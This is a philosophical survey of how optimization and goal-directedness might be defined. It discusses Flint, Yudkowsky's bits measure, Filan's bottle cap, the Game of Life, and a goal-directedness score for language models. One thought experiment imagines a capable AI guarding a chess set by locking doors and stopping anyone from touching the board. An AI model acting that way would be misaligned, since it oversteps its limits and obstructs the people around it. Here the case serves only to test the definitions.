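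Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) raise an objection from the opposite side in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They study Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, every cell's value rises or falls according to a fixed rule applied to a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Some starting patterns produce compact shapes, called creatures, that travel across the grid and keep their form. They placed four kinds of creature in ten environments with blocked regions, from which no information could reach the creatures. They released each creature in 360 directions and followed it for up to 2,000 steps. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions or travel along their edges, though nobody had designed them to do so. The fourth usually died on contact.

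To find out how this works, Cool and colleagues blocked a three-by-three patch of cells at each point on each creature's body. Many of these disturbances distorted the creature temporarily, and it then recovered its shape but not always its direction of travel. The largest turns followed long, severe distortions, and the same disturbance slightly further along the body could have been fatal. In dynamical terms, the creature's shape is the attractor and its heading is free to vary, so a disturbance that nearly pushes it out of the basin of attraction may leave it with a different heading. In three of the four kinds of creature, the new heading tends to be away from the danger.

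A Lenia creature therefore has an attractor, a basin and a fairly rich way of recovering from disturbances. But the simulated world has no variable for energy, so the creature is neither near thermodynamic equilibrium nor far from it, and Heylighen's restriction excludes it however it behaves. Cool and colleagues report that he made the restriction because a ball in a bowl does not show what people would intuitively call goal-directedness. They would prefer to place the ball, the Lenia creature and the human being on one scale, by the complexity of their attractors and basins. They have not yet built this scale, and they describe the creatures only as "perhaps" goal-directed.

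Heylighen's defenders could reply that every simulation runs on a physical computer, which uses electricity and is far from equilibrium while it operates. Flint insists on this kind of description, in which the system that finds the square root of two is the computer with all its atoms. But a computer also uses electricity when it simulates a marble in a bowl. The simulated marble would then meet a condition that the real marble fails, although the two follow the same path. However one describes a simulation, the restriction does not distinguish the simulated marble from the Lenia creature.

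### Learning across environments

In a review beneath Flint's essay, the reviewer regards the optimizing system as a familiar attractor under a new name and finds that it lacks an essential property of AI. The reviewer proposes that agency equals optimization plus learning. An ordinary optimizing system steers one particular world towards an outcome, while an agent can do so in any of a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

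The reviewer has an answer for anyone who accepts the marble as an optimizer. If attractors are what matters, the reviewer argues, then the study of "optimization risks" has to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, as well as runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator. These dangers need quite different remedies from those for AI, so a concept that groups them together doesn't help anyone find the remedies. Nagel's complaint about a concept that fails to differentiate has a practical consequence here.

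This test has to require learning explicitly, because success in many environments is not enough to exclude the marble. The marble reaches the lowest point of a round, oval or lopsided bowl with no information about the shape in advance. If each bowl is a separate environment, the marble succeeds in a whole class of them. The program that finds the square root of two could likewise minimize many other smooth functions.

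In a task that does require learning, food is behind one of two identical doors, always the left door in some worlds and always the right door in others. A device that always goes left succeeds in half of the worlds. A rat that goes left on the first day, and goes right from then on if it finds nothing, succeeds in all of them with at most one mistake, because what happened on the first day affects what it does on the second. The next movement of a marble in oil depends only on its present position. If the marble is released a hundred times on the left side of a surface with a shallow hollow on the left and a deep one on the right, it will roll into the shallow hollow every time.

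The requirement of learning thus excludes the marble, the pendulums, the weight on a spring, the marble run and the hovering ball. No other repair excludes all of these without relying on intuition about which cases to leave out. But the requirement also excludes the simple thermostat, the Watt governor, the homing torpedo and the regulation of water in the blood, which don't need to learn anything and which the cybernetic definitions were meant to cover. This is an objection to using the reviewer's formula to solve the equilibrium problem, but not to the formula as an account of agency in AI, which is how the reviewer proposed it.

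A test for learning may pick out a different property from having a goal. Some thermostats record how quickly a house warms up and use the record to decide when to switch on the heating in the morning. These thermostats learn and ordinary ones do not, but if either kind has a goal, both have the same one, which is to have the house at the set temperature.

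## A capped bottle: how small the target set must be, and how states are counted

A bottle cap gets a very high score on one well-known measure of optimization, even though the water in the bottle is already where it will stay. The AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan published this example in 2018 and credited it to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Filan worried that people might unknowingly train a neural network that carries out its own optimization, and he wanted a definition that would let someone check a program for this before running it.

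Filan criticized a family of definitions by which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Without a cap, the water evaporates, or spills when someone knocks the bottle over. A cap keeps nearly all of it in, so by these definitions the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thought this was wrong because the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep water in.

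### The cap's score in bits

Yudkowsky's definition belongs to this family. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes, which fixes how much each outcome counts. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. The power of an optimization process is then

bits = log₂(size of the whole space / size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

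An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the space scores 10 bits.

Suppose a bottle takes up a thousandth of the space in a cupboard and contains 100 molecules of water. Without the bottle, each molecule would be equally likely to be anywhere in the cupboard. The chance of all 100 being in the bottle's space would be (1/1,000)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the score is log₂(10³⁰⁰), about 997 bits. Typing one particular string of 212 letters, out of all possible strings of that length, would get the same score. If one molecule were outside the bottle, the score would be 980 bits. A real half-litre bottle, with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, would score about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits.

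These scores depend on what would have happened without the cap. Suppose instead that the 100 molecules start in an open bottle and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of still being there a minute later. The cap then scores only 0.14 bits for keeping them all inside for that minute.

Yudkowsky would not call the cap an optimizer in either case. He adds that talk of optimization is justified only if no better description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we need not suppose that it wants to. Likewise, "a rigid lid is in the way" describes the cap better than any account of its aims. Filan accepts that this criterion excludes the cap but is uncomfortable with it. He thinks a system can be easy to predict from its source code and still be an optimizer, as the square-root program seems to be. Yudkowsky calls the criterion epistemic and grants that a sufficiently powerful mind could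 predict a human being as a set of moving parts. The same person could therefore be an optimizer for one observer and not for another.

### A target set no smaller than the basin

Flint excludes the cap without referring to what an observer knows. The basin of attraction and the target set are both the set of configurations in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system does not move from a larger set to a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint excludes a rock on a beach for the same reason. The cybernetic accounts did not require the target set to be smaller than the basin, so the difficulties that come with this requirement are new.

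One reader of Flint's essay objected that he had chosen the basin arbitrarily. Suppose the cap let molecules in but not out. All the water vapour in the room would end up in the bottle, yet someone who defined the basin as the inside of the bottle would still conclude that nothing had been optimized. The remedy is to define the basin as the largest set of states from which the system reaches the target set. It is then the inside of the bottle for an ordinary cap and the whole room for the special one. (The special cap would need a source of power, because a passive one would violate the second law of thermodynamics.)

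Even an ordinary plastic cap is an optimizing system with respect to its own shape, since it springs back after a gentle squeeze. This is another case of the equilibrium problem, which the size clause does not solve.

The clause also excludes some systems that seem to have goals. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once someone disturbs the pieces. It might lock the doors, stop anyone from touching the board and prepare for fires. But it can succeed only from states in which the pieces are already in place, so its target set is as large as its basin. An AI that would put fallen pieces back would qualify, even if it protected the board so well that no piece ever fell.

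Flint could include the first guardian by narrowing the target set to states in which the pieces are in place and no hand is near the board. The basin would then also contain states in which a hand is approaching, and the guardian would move the system from there into the target set. But the same change would include the bottle again. If the target set contains only states in which the water is inside and still, then the system moves from a larger set to a smaller one as the water settles after a shake. The cap contributes to this, because without it some of the shaken water would spill.

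Filan later found that comparing a system with its absence can also exclude genuine optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which a person does something freely but a hidden arrangement would have made them do it anyway. If a second guardian in the next room would take over whenever the first was missing, the chess set would be no safer with the first guardian than without it. The comparison therefore doesn't count the first guardian as an optimizer, even though it is the one blocking every hand. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it treats both guardians and the board as one system and doesn't depend on what would happen if a part were absent.

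### Whether the response has to vary

The cybernetic accounts excluded passive stability by setting conditions on how a system gets its result. In the 1943 classification, the cap is passive because it supplies no energy, whereas the guardian is active. But energy is a poor guide. Some shops keep warm air in with a fan above the door that blows a steady sheet of air downwards. The fan uses power but, like the cap, does not respond to what it holds back.

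Sommerhoff's directive correlation excludes the fan and the cap because it requires the response to change with the circumstances. The cap sits in the same place wherever the molecules come from, and the fan blows the same way whatever the warm air does. The guardian moves to whichever side a hand comes from, and it would fail if it went to the wrong side, so it meets the condition even though the pieces never move. Sommerhoff's condition works better than the size clause for these cases.

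It also sets its own standard for how demanding an outcome has to be. The tracking gun's 21 readings give 441 combinations of aircraft position and aim, and only 21 of them hit. With the 10-kilometre bomb, all 441 succeed.

However, the cap fails Sommerhoff's condition only if we count its position as its response. If we instead count the force it exerts on a molecule, the response depends on where the molecule strikes and how fast it is moving. A push in the wrong place would let the molecule out, so the cap now satisfies the definition. To exclude it, Sommerhoff would need the kind of independence condition that failed for the marble. His condition also requires an observer to separate a response from its surroundings, which Flint's definition does not.

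The guardian could also bolt a steel box over the chess set and leave. No response would vary after that, so there would be no directive correlation, even though the pieces would be safer than before. One can reasonably reply that the optimizing ended when the guardian finished the box, which is now like the cap on the bottle. But this may be unwelcome to anyone who wants to predict outcomes, because the box is at least as much of an obstacle to moving a pawn as the guardian was.

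### What "smaller" means

Flint doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. One reader asked whether a system would qualify if its target set had one state fewer than the whole configuration space. If there are 256 states and 255 of them are in the target set, Yudkowsky's formula gives 0.006 bits. This suggests treating size as a matter of degree and scoring a system by log₂(basin/target).

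But such a score depends heavily on the choice of configuration space. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero scores 8 bits, because the variable can start with any of 256 values and always ends with the same one. If the program also resets ten bits of memory that nothing uses, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, starting states and still one final state, so the score rises to 18 bits, although nothing of interest has changed. Each bit cleared adds one bit to the score, so a program that clears a gigabyte of memory scores 8 billion bits.

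Unused variables don't affect the score if the process leaves them alone. If the program doesn't touch the ten extra bits, the target set contains 1,024 of the 262,144 states and the score stays at 8. Unused variables inflate the score only when they also settle, but in physical systems many irrelevant things do, such as vibrations and ripples.

Requiring the variables to be independent does not solve this. An unused bit can take either value whatever the values of the others, so the ten bits are independent in Nagel's sense. Their independence raises the score, because each bit doubles the number of possible starting states. The requirement would only prevent double counting. If the ten extra bits were copies of bits in the variable, there would still be 256 starting states.

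In a space with infinitely many states, "smaller" is unclear. A good square-root program can start from any positive number and finish in a narrow interval around the root. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that this interval can be the same size as the basin. Mathematicians count two sets as the same size if their members can be paired off one to one, and the points of the interval can be paired off this way with all the positive numbers.

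Comparing lengths restores the difference, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose a program can start anywhere from 1 to 100 and finishes between 1.41 and 1.42. On an ordinary scale, the basin is 9,900 times as long as the target set, which gives 13.3 bits. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 652, which gives 9.3 bits. If the program stores the reciprocal of its estimate, the ratio is 198, which gives 7.6 bits.

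Hitting an exact point causes a further problem. A discussion of *draft introduction to optimization* applies Yudkowsky's measure to the numbers from 0 to 1, with lower numbers preferred and intervals of equal length given equal weight. A result of 0.001 would score about 10 bits, but a result of exactly 0 would score infinitely many.

### Choosing the simplest description

The reader who raised the problem of unused variables suggested using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space that gives the simplest adequate description. They suspected that the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions, and hoped for something like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but the theorem shows that for any two general-purpose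 languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on the object.

Observers who agree about complexity can still disagree about optimization. "Clear 8 bits" and "clear 8 billion bits" are both very short instructions, and the theorem allows the first to be slightly shorter in one language and the second in another. Two observers who follow Occam's razor could therefore choose different spaces and get scores that differ by a factor of a billion.

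The simplest possible space has only one state, in which nothing ever happens, so a description must also help predict something. Yudkowsky's essay contains a version of this idea, that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total message needed to report both the claim and the observed events. This is a reasonable way to compare two descriptions of the same observations. But message length can't determine whether to observe the unused bits, which belong in the message if and only if someone wants to predict them.

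### A world with fixed states

Conway's Game of Life is a simulated world in which nobody can add variables at will. It is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* uses this world to make Flint's ideas precise. It defines a pattern of cells as robust for a property, within a set of surroundings, if the board eventually has that property when the pattern is placed in any of those surroundings.

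A block, a two-by-two square of live cells that stays as it is, is this world's equivalent of the bottle cap. A moving pattern called a glider usually destroys it on contact. An eater is the equivalent of a ball in a valley. It absorbs gliders arriving from a certain direction and is then alone on the board again. But the block does recover from losing one cell, because the gap has exactly three live neighbours and so fills at the next step. Counting only the intact block and the four versions missing one cell, five states lead to one, for a score of 2.3 bits.

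The problem of unused variables also arises here. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because a lone live cell dies and leaves the board empty again. A later correction withdrew the example. Every finite pattern has empty space around it where stray cells can die, so the same reasoning would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. If a stray cell may or may not be present at each of k places, far from the pattern and from each other, then 2ᵏ starting boards lead to the same result, and k has no upper limit on an infinite grid.

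In the discussion of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, one commentator proposed keeping such cases but dividing them into parts that do not affect each other. If two planets 20 light years from Earth are about to collide, the collision is one optimizing system and life on Earth is another. This would separate the stray cells from the pattern. But it would also split the 8-bit variable into eight systems, because the program that clears memory resets each bit without regard to the others. Nothing would then distinguish those eight bits from the ten unused ones.

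The work leaves the measure of size open. Candidates include the number of patterns in a set, the number of live cells, the area they cover, Kolmogorov complexity, and Leonid Levin's variant of it, which also takes running time into account. So fixing the list of variables does not determine how to count the states.

The size clause is also easier to satisfy in the Game of Life than in the real world. Different boards can turn into the same board, as the intact and damaged blocks do, so the number of possible states falls. Under the laws of physics, two different states of a closed system, specified exactly at the level of atoms, never become the same state.

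### Temperatures and microstates

An insulated metal bar that is hotter at one end gradually reaches an even temperature. To see how much this counts as optimization, suppose the heat consists of a million separate units, each able to be in either half of the bar. We'll call the temperature even if each half has between 495,000 and 505,000 units.

There are 1,000,001 ways to divide the total between the halves, and 10,001 of them are classed as even. If we count these divisions, each of which corresponds to a difference in temperature, the target set is about 1 per cent of the space and the bar scores 6.6 bits. We could instead count microstates, which are complete descriptions of where each unit is. Fewer than one microstate in 10²² is uneven, because there are far more ways to share the units almost equally than to put most of them on one side. The target set is then nearly the whole space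 and the score is practically zero, although the bar behaves the same way under both descriptions.

The universe as a whole tends towards maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread out almost uniformly. Flint counts microstates, and nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already like this, while those with stars and galaxies are extremely rare. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. One reader replied that if we instead count large-scale states, such as temperature and density, the universe has a tiny target set and is an extremely powerful but very slow optimizer.

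Flint's reasoning about the universe would exclude his other examples too. Another reader argued from the second law of thermodynamics that no closed physical system meets the definition. Since microstates never merge, a target set that receives every microstate in the basin must be at least as large as the basin.

When the 5-gram marble settles at the bottom of its bowl, about 0.005 joules become heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of microstates available to the marble and bowl by about 2 to the power of 2 × 10¹⁸. The states with the marble at the bottom therefore make up nearly all of the basin, just as high-entropy states make up nearly all configurations of the universe. The same holds for the building crew in the sealed chamber, whose work turns food into heat. Supplying power from outside, as Flint suggests, would change this only if heat could also leave, and then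 the system would no longer be closed.

Flint's time limit does not help with counting either, because microstates don't merge even over short periods. The limit does fit Dovetail's point in *Defining optimization* that optimization may be only a temporary property of a system's path, because physical laws are often ergodic. Roughly, this means that a system left alone long enough will spread over all the states available to it.

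The marble and the house can still count as optimization if we ignore the heat and consider only where the marble or the bricks are. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with the example of a switch that will decide whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing a switch that could be in either position into the right one releases at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon, so disorder has decreased relative to their preferences. He added that if preferences did not single out some variables, the second law would make optimization impossible.

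In Yudkowsky's definition, the preference ordering determines which variables matter. Flint's definition has no preferences, so an observer has to choose them. This is why the scores for the bar and the universe conflict.

### Looking for a measure without an observer

Specifying preferences is not enough to determine a score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures and replaces the count of states with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. This makes explicit the choice that changed the bottle cap's score from 997 bits to 0.14. One commentator on the review argued that finding the right default "is the entire problem", since it requires knowing beforehand that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The review also discusses a measure based on how much better the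 outcomes are than the worst possible one. Adding a terrible outcome to the list changes this score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening, much as unused bits change the score of the program that clears memory.

A reply to the commentator proposed Kolmogorov complexity as a property of the world that does not depend on anyone's expectations. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water because its molecules are arranged regularly, which takes less information to describe. The difference hardly depends on the choice of description language. For typical states, complexity is very close to thermodynamic entropy measured in bits, and the heat that water gives off when it freezes corresponds to a fall of about 3.8 bits per molecule.

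This makes it a poor measure of optimization. A litre of water loses about 10²⁶ bits when it freezes overnight, while placing 10,000 bricks to the nearest millimetre fixes a few hundred thousand. In a closed system such as Flint's sealed chamber, the complexity hardly changes, because the starting state, the laws of physics and the time elapsed together give a short description of the final state. The total is almost the same whether the crew builds the house or leaves the bricks in a heap. For the measure to register the house, someone would have to choose to describe the bricks and leave out the heat.

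Dovetail reports in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and it still lists the capped bottle as a difficult case.

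## A cat at an empty mousehole: goals that are absent or never reached

A cat can crouch at a mousehole all afternoon and catch nothing. The problem of the missing goal-object arises if no mouse lives there, because nothing behind the hole can send the cat signals or be correlated with what it does. If a mouse lives there but never comes out, the object exists and the cat still fails to reach its goal. This problem of failure affects every account that identifies goals by observed success. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

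### The missing goal-object

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow assumed that the goal-object exists, because it has to send signals and be correlated with the behaviour. But in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet, later called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and astronomers looked for it for decades. Their search was clearly purposeful, even though Vulcan doesn't exist and so could not send signals or have a telescope pointed at it.

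Richard Taylor began the debate over such definitions with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), which noted that a perfectly still object counts as "behaving" if the things around it move. He also complained that the 1943 paper used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. Two things must both exist to be correlated, whether the word means that they stand in some mutual relation, as Taylor took it to, or more strictly that they stand in a constant one, like the two hands of a clock.

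Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper and had offered no conception of purpose himself. One of their own examples of a goal-directed system was a weighted roulette wheel, whose goal is a resting position of the wheel and not a separate object. Tugby traces the problem of missing and unreached goals to Taylor's rejoinder, which also explained purpose by belief and desire. Taylor used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Beliefs can be false, so on this account a person can look for matches in a drawer that contains none. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not adopt this solution, because they wanted a definition that mentioned no mental states and covered torpedoes.

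The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed both problems in a 1959 article and a 1963 book, and the example of the cat comes from the book. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the treatment of systems as black boxes, and that both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. Later critics examined the concept itself. Tugby reports an argument by Lowell Nissen and Justin Garson that negative feedback, by definition, changes behaviour through input from the target, so a nonexistent target cannot take part in it.

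This argument works for torpedoes but not for thermostats. If the boiler breaks down and the room is at 12°C, a thermostat set to 20°C still registers an error of 8 degrees, even if the room has never been at 20°C, because the signal comes from the room. When a goal is a condition rather than an object, feedback needs only a measurement and a setting to compare it with.

Searches are harder to describe in this way. Suppose someone looks for matches in ten drawers and finds none. The person opens each drawer because the previous one had no matches, so the results do control the behaviour. But the quantity that shrinks is the number of unopened drawers, and it would shrink in the same way if the person were looking for a key. Feedback explains how the search proceeds but not what makes it a search for matches.

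*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) also raises the problem of the missing object, against a measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. The measure scores behaviour by how well an observer can predict it by assuming that it is optimal for a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so the assumption does not help predict the mouse's path, and the mouse scores zero. They object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. A mouse that searches every square scores the same as one that wanders at random.

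They are right about the tie, but it arises because the model of the grid rules out cheese from the start. If the model allows even a small chance of cheese in some square, a systematic search is more likely to find it in a limited time, so the searching mouse can score higher. Its score then depends partly on grids that contain cheese, although the mouse is not in one of them.

### From observed success to counterfactuals

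The usual answer to the problem of failure also appeals to other possible situations. Plasticity requires actual success, so Nissen called theories based on it "trial and success" theories. They have no obvious way to describe a missile that follows a decoy into the sea, or a machine that overshoots its target every time.

Braithwaite could appeal to similar behaviour in the past, since other cats have caught mice after crouching at holes. That would account for a single failure, but not for the search for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, or for a new type of missile that has missed in every test. If the theory dropped the requirement of success, we would have no way to tell which outcome is the goal, such as whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bowl of cream.

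In 1976 Woodfield considered a better repair, on which the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have chased it, changing course as necessary, and caught it. Sommerhoff's definition already had this form, because it covers a range of alternative circumstances, most of which never occur. The repair is still reductive, since it refers only to what the cat would do, not to what it wants.

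Tugby argues that this repair has the same problem as attempts to define dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, the tendency to break when struck. On a simple counterfactual definition, a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, but it fails the definition because no current would flow. In general, a fink removes a disposition in the circumstances that would have revealed it.

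In Tugby's version, the cat's owner would bring out some salmon at the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would therefore not catch the mouse, even though catching one is its goal now. Tugby also adapts Scheffler's example of a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. If the door opened, the dog would feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay, so the counterfactual test would give the wrong answer about why it was pawing. Nissen used similar cases against Nagel in 1981, such as a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if they saw an intimidating lock.

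In 1997 David Lewis tried to exclude finks by requiring that the object keep the internal property responsible for the disposition until the effect has had time to occur. For the cat, this means that if a mouse had appeared, and the cat had kept certain features of its mind and body for long enough, it would have caught the mouse. It is hard to choose which features must stay the same. If the cat's whole brain had to stay exactly as it was, the cat could not notice the mouse. If only its desire for a mouse has to stay the same, the definition uses the kind of concept it was supposed to explain. The condition is more useful for a torpedo, because an engineer can require the wiring to stay the same while the error signal changes.

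Lewis's condition does not exclude antidotes, which leave the internal property intact but block its effect from outside. A sufficiently large pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent it. Tugby's parallel example is a bird of prey that hunts where its prey often cast strange shadows. The shadows disorient the bird, so it fails to kill, although killing is its goal. A decoy can similarly keep a missile from hitting its target.

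Woodfield's formula includes a clause for goals that are absent or never reached, which says that the behaviour would have reached its end if there had been no obstacles. He counted the absence of something essential, such as the mouse, as an obstacle. Nobody could list every possible obstacle in advance, but if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the clause is true of everything. A stone in a field would reach the Moon if nothing, including gravity and the lack of a rocket, prevented it. Requiring "ideal" conditions is no better. As Tugby points out, we would already have to know that a dog's goal is to leave a cave to know that a deep freeze outside is not ideal.

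Tugby finds more promise in an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing has a disposition only if the effect would occur in a suitable proportion of cases. For example, the cat might succeed in 40 out of 100 situations in which a mouse appears, and the owner might have salmon ready in only one of the other 60. The account therefore deals with rare finks and antidotes, but it still gives the wrong answer for a bird whose prey always cast shadows. The proportion also depends on how one counts the situations, and the same difficulty arises with the sizes of target sets.

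Tugby favors the view that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain systems, which explains the counterfactuals and cannot be reduced to them. The cat could then have its goal whatever its owner does. This view would not help an observer decide whether an unfamiliar system has the power, since the evidence would still come from what the system does in various circumstances.

### Failure inside and outside the basin

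Flint's definition doesn't require a goal-object, because a target set is a set of states. The cat's configuration space can include all positions of the cat and a mouse, as well as states with no mouse. The target set consists of the states in which the cat has caught a mouse. An empty mousehole is then a state from which the system does not reach the target set, so the problem of the missing goal-object doesn't apply to this definition.

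Many cases of failure are equally easy to describe. If the cat catches any mouse that comes within two metres, and no others, then the basin of attraction contains the states with a mouse that close. States in which the hole is empty or the owner is holding salmon are outside the basin. They are not counterexamples, because the definition doesn't require the cat to succeed from everywhere. Flint's vocabulary is awkward here, though. *The ground of optimization* describes a system that has left its basin as having "died", but this cat can succeed again once a mouse comes close enough.

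A more serious difficulty is that the stone in the field is also outside a basin. If the configuration space includes rockets, then in some states the stone is aboard one on its way to the Moon. The definition gives no reason to say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse but the stone is not trying to reach the Moon. The cat seems much closer to its basin than the stone, but the definition includes no measure of that distance.

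Some systems fail from almost every starting point. The simple torpedo described earlier reduces its error only if k, the strength of its correction, is between 0 and 2. With k = 1.9, an error of 10 degrees becomes −9 and then 8.1, and the torpedo gradually settles on its course. With k = 2.1, the error becomes −11 and then 12.1, and it keeps growing. This torpedo stays on course only if it starts with no error at all. Its basin is no larger than its target set, so it is not an optimizing system with respect to the correct course.

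Yet the two torpedoes have the same sensors and wiring, and a slight turn of one knob would make the second behave like the first. It is therefore natural to say that the second has the same goal but pursues it badly. Flint's verdict correctly predicts where the second torpedo will go, but the problem of failure still applies for anyone who wants to distinguish a faulty homing device from one that isn't homing at all.

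The same point is clearer when the goal is impossible. Suppose that one program searches for four positive fifth powers that add up to a fifth power, and another searches for two. The first can succeed, because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Multiplying all five numbers by 2, 3 and so on gives more solutions, so the program will find one even if someone moves it further along in its search. The second program will never succeed, because mathematicians proved in the 1820s that no two positive fifth powers add up to another, so its target set is empty. Only the first program is an optimizing system, although the code of the two may differ by a single number.

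The definition also cannot distinguish one impossible goal from another, because they all have the same target set, the empty set. A program that looks for two positive fifth powers that sum to a fifth power therefore has the same target as one that looks for two positive seventh powers that sum to a seventh power. We could instead define each program's target as having checked every number up to some limit, but then finding a solution would not be part of the goal.

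### Goals without a final state

A goal can also lack a target set because every state has a better one. One reader of Flint's essay gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Flint found the same difficulty with a person who works to make money, noting that their bank balance has no upper bound and so no fixed point. An observer could put every balance above £1 million in the target set, but that threshold would be arbitrary and would not explain why the person keeps working after reaching it.

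Several readers proposed ranking all the states and asking whether the system moves up the ranking. Dovetail uses "optimizing system" for a system whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* adds that the ordering need not represent anyone's preferences. The ordering also need not have an end, and Altair's *draft inferring minimizers* distinguishes orderings that have a least element from those that do not. The proposal extends Flint's definition, because a target set is an ordering with two ranks and a longer ordering is a series of target sets, such as balances above £1,000, above £2,000 and so on.

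An ordering also gives a meaning to "evolve towards", a phrase that, as one reader noted, Flint had not defined. By the equation given earlier, the marble in oil gets ever closer to the bottom of its bowl but never arrives, so it never enters a target set that contains only the lowest point. If the ordering ranks positions higher the closer they are to the bottom, the marble is always moving up the ordering.

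This helps less with the case of the cat, because on Altair's account a state does not rank higher merely because it is likely to lead to a better one. Altair gives the example of a rocket that is supposed to bring rock samples back to Earth. Samples sitting in the rocket before launch rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch. By the same rule, a cat waiting at a hole ranks no higher than a sleeping cat unless the waiting cat eventually catches something.

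Orderings also create an open-ended version of the equilibrium problem. A savings account that pays 5 per cent interest a year moves up the ordering as reliably as the person who works for money, but it does nothing that resembles trying. Any positive balance will eventually pass any threshold (£1,000 becomes £1 million in 142 years), and the account keeps growing after a withdrawal.

The greatest drawback is that someone can fit an ordering to almost any path by ranking each state above the one before it. Altair acknowledges this in reply to a comment and regards the problem as solved. *Defining optimization* lists it among the difficult cases that a good definition should clarify, but does not treat it as a serious challenge. The problem remains even if the system is started in many different states. If it never returns to an earlier state, one can rank every state below its successor,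 and the system will move up the ordering from wherever it starts. Smoke drifting from a chimney would then be optimizing for whatever shape it takes next. Excluding such cases requires limiting which orderings are allowed, for example by preferring simple ones, and this brings back the earlier difficulties with choosing the simplest description.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises two further objections to using orderings to compare systems. First, the result may depend on when the systems are compared, as when one saver is ahead after ten years and another after twenty. Second, an ordering may not settle which system is better when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one strategy reaches the best state half the time and the third-best state otherwise, while another always reaches the second-best. The second strategy is better on average if the three states are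 worth 10, 9 and 0 (9 against 5), but worse if they are worth 10, 1 and 0 (1 against 5). The comparison therefore requires a numerical value for each state, which an ordering doesn't provide. This is a good objection to using orderings to measure the strength of optimization. It matters less if the only question is whether a system is moving in a certain direction, and for open-ended goals an ordering is still better than an arbitrary threshold.

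### Which perturbations count

Flint's phrase "despite perturbations" cannot mean every perturbation. In *The ground of optimization*, the ball in the valley recovers from changes to its position and speed, but not from being turned into a cube. If the definition counted only the perturbations a system recovers from, it would be as trivial as Woodfield's clause about obstacles.

Flint's definition can avoid the charge of triviality, as long as the observer specifies the target set before seeing where the system goes. Which states lead to that set is then a matter of fact, and it may be that no states outside it do, as with the torpedo whose k is 2.1. Woodfield's clause, by contrast, could never be false if anything that prevented the outcome counted as an obstacle.

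The choice of perturbations still affects the verdict on particular cases. If the configuration space includes the owner and the salmon, the cat has a smaller basin. If it leaves them out, the cat is described as catching every mouse within range, even though the fink is still in the house. Likewise, a self-driving car may seem robust when it is tested only on dry roads, but not when the tests include ice. A claim that a system is robust therefore conveys little unless it comes with a list of the disturbances it covers.

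### Separating ability from effort

A practical way to treat failure is to measure separately what a system is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

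The random result is the average for a policy that chooses its actions at random. The achievable result is the average the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the model does no better than chance.

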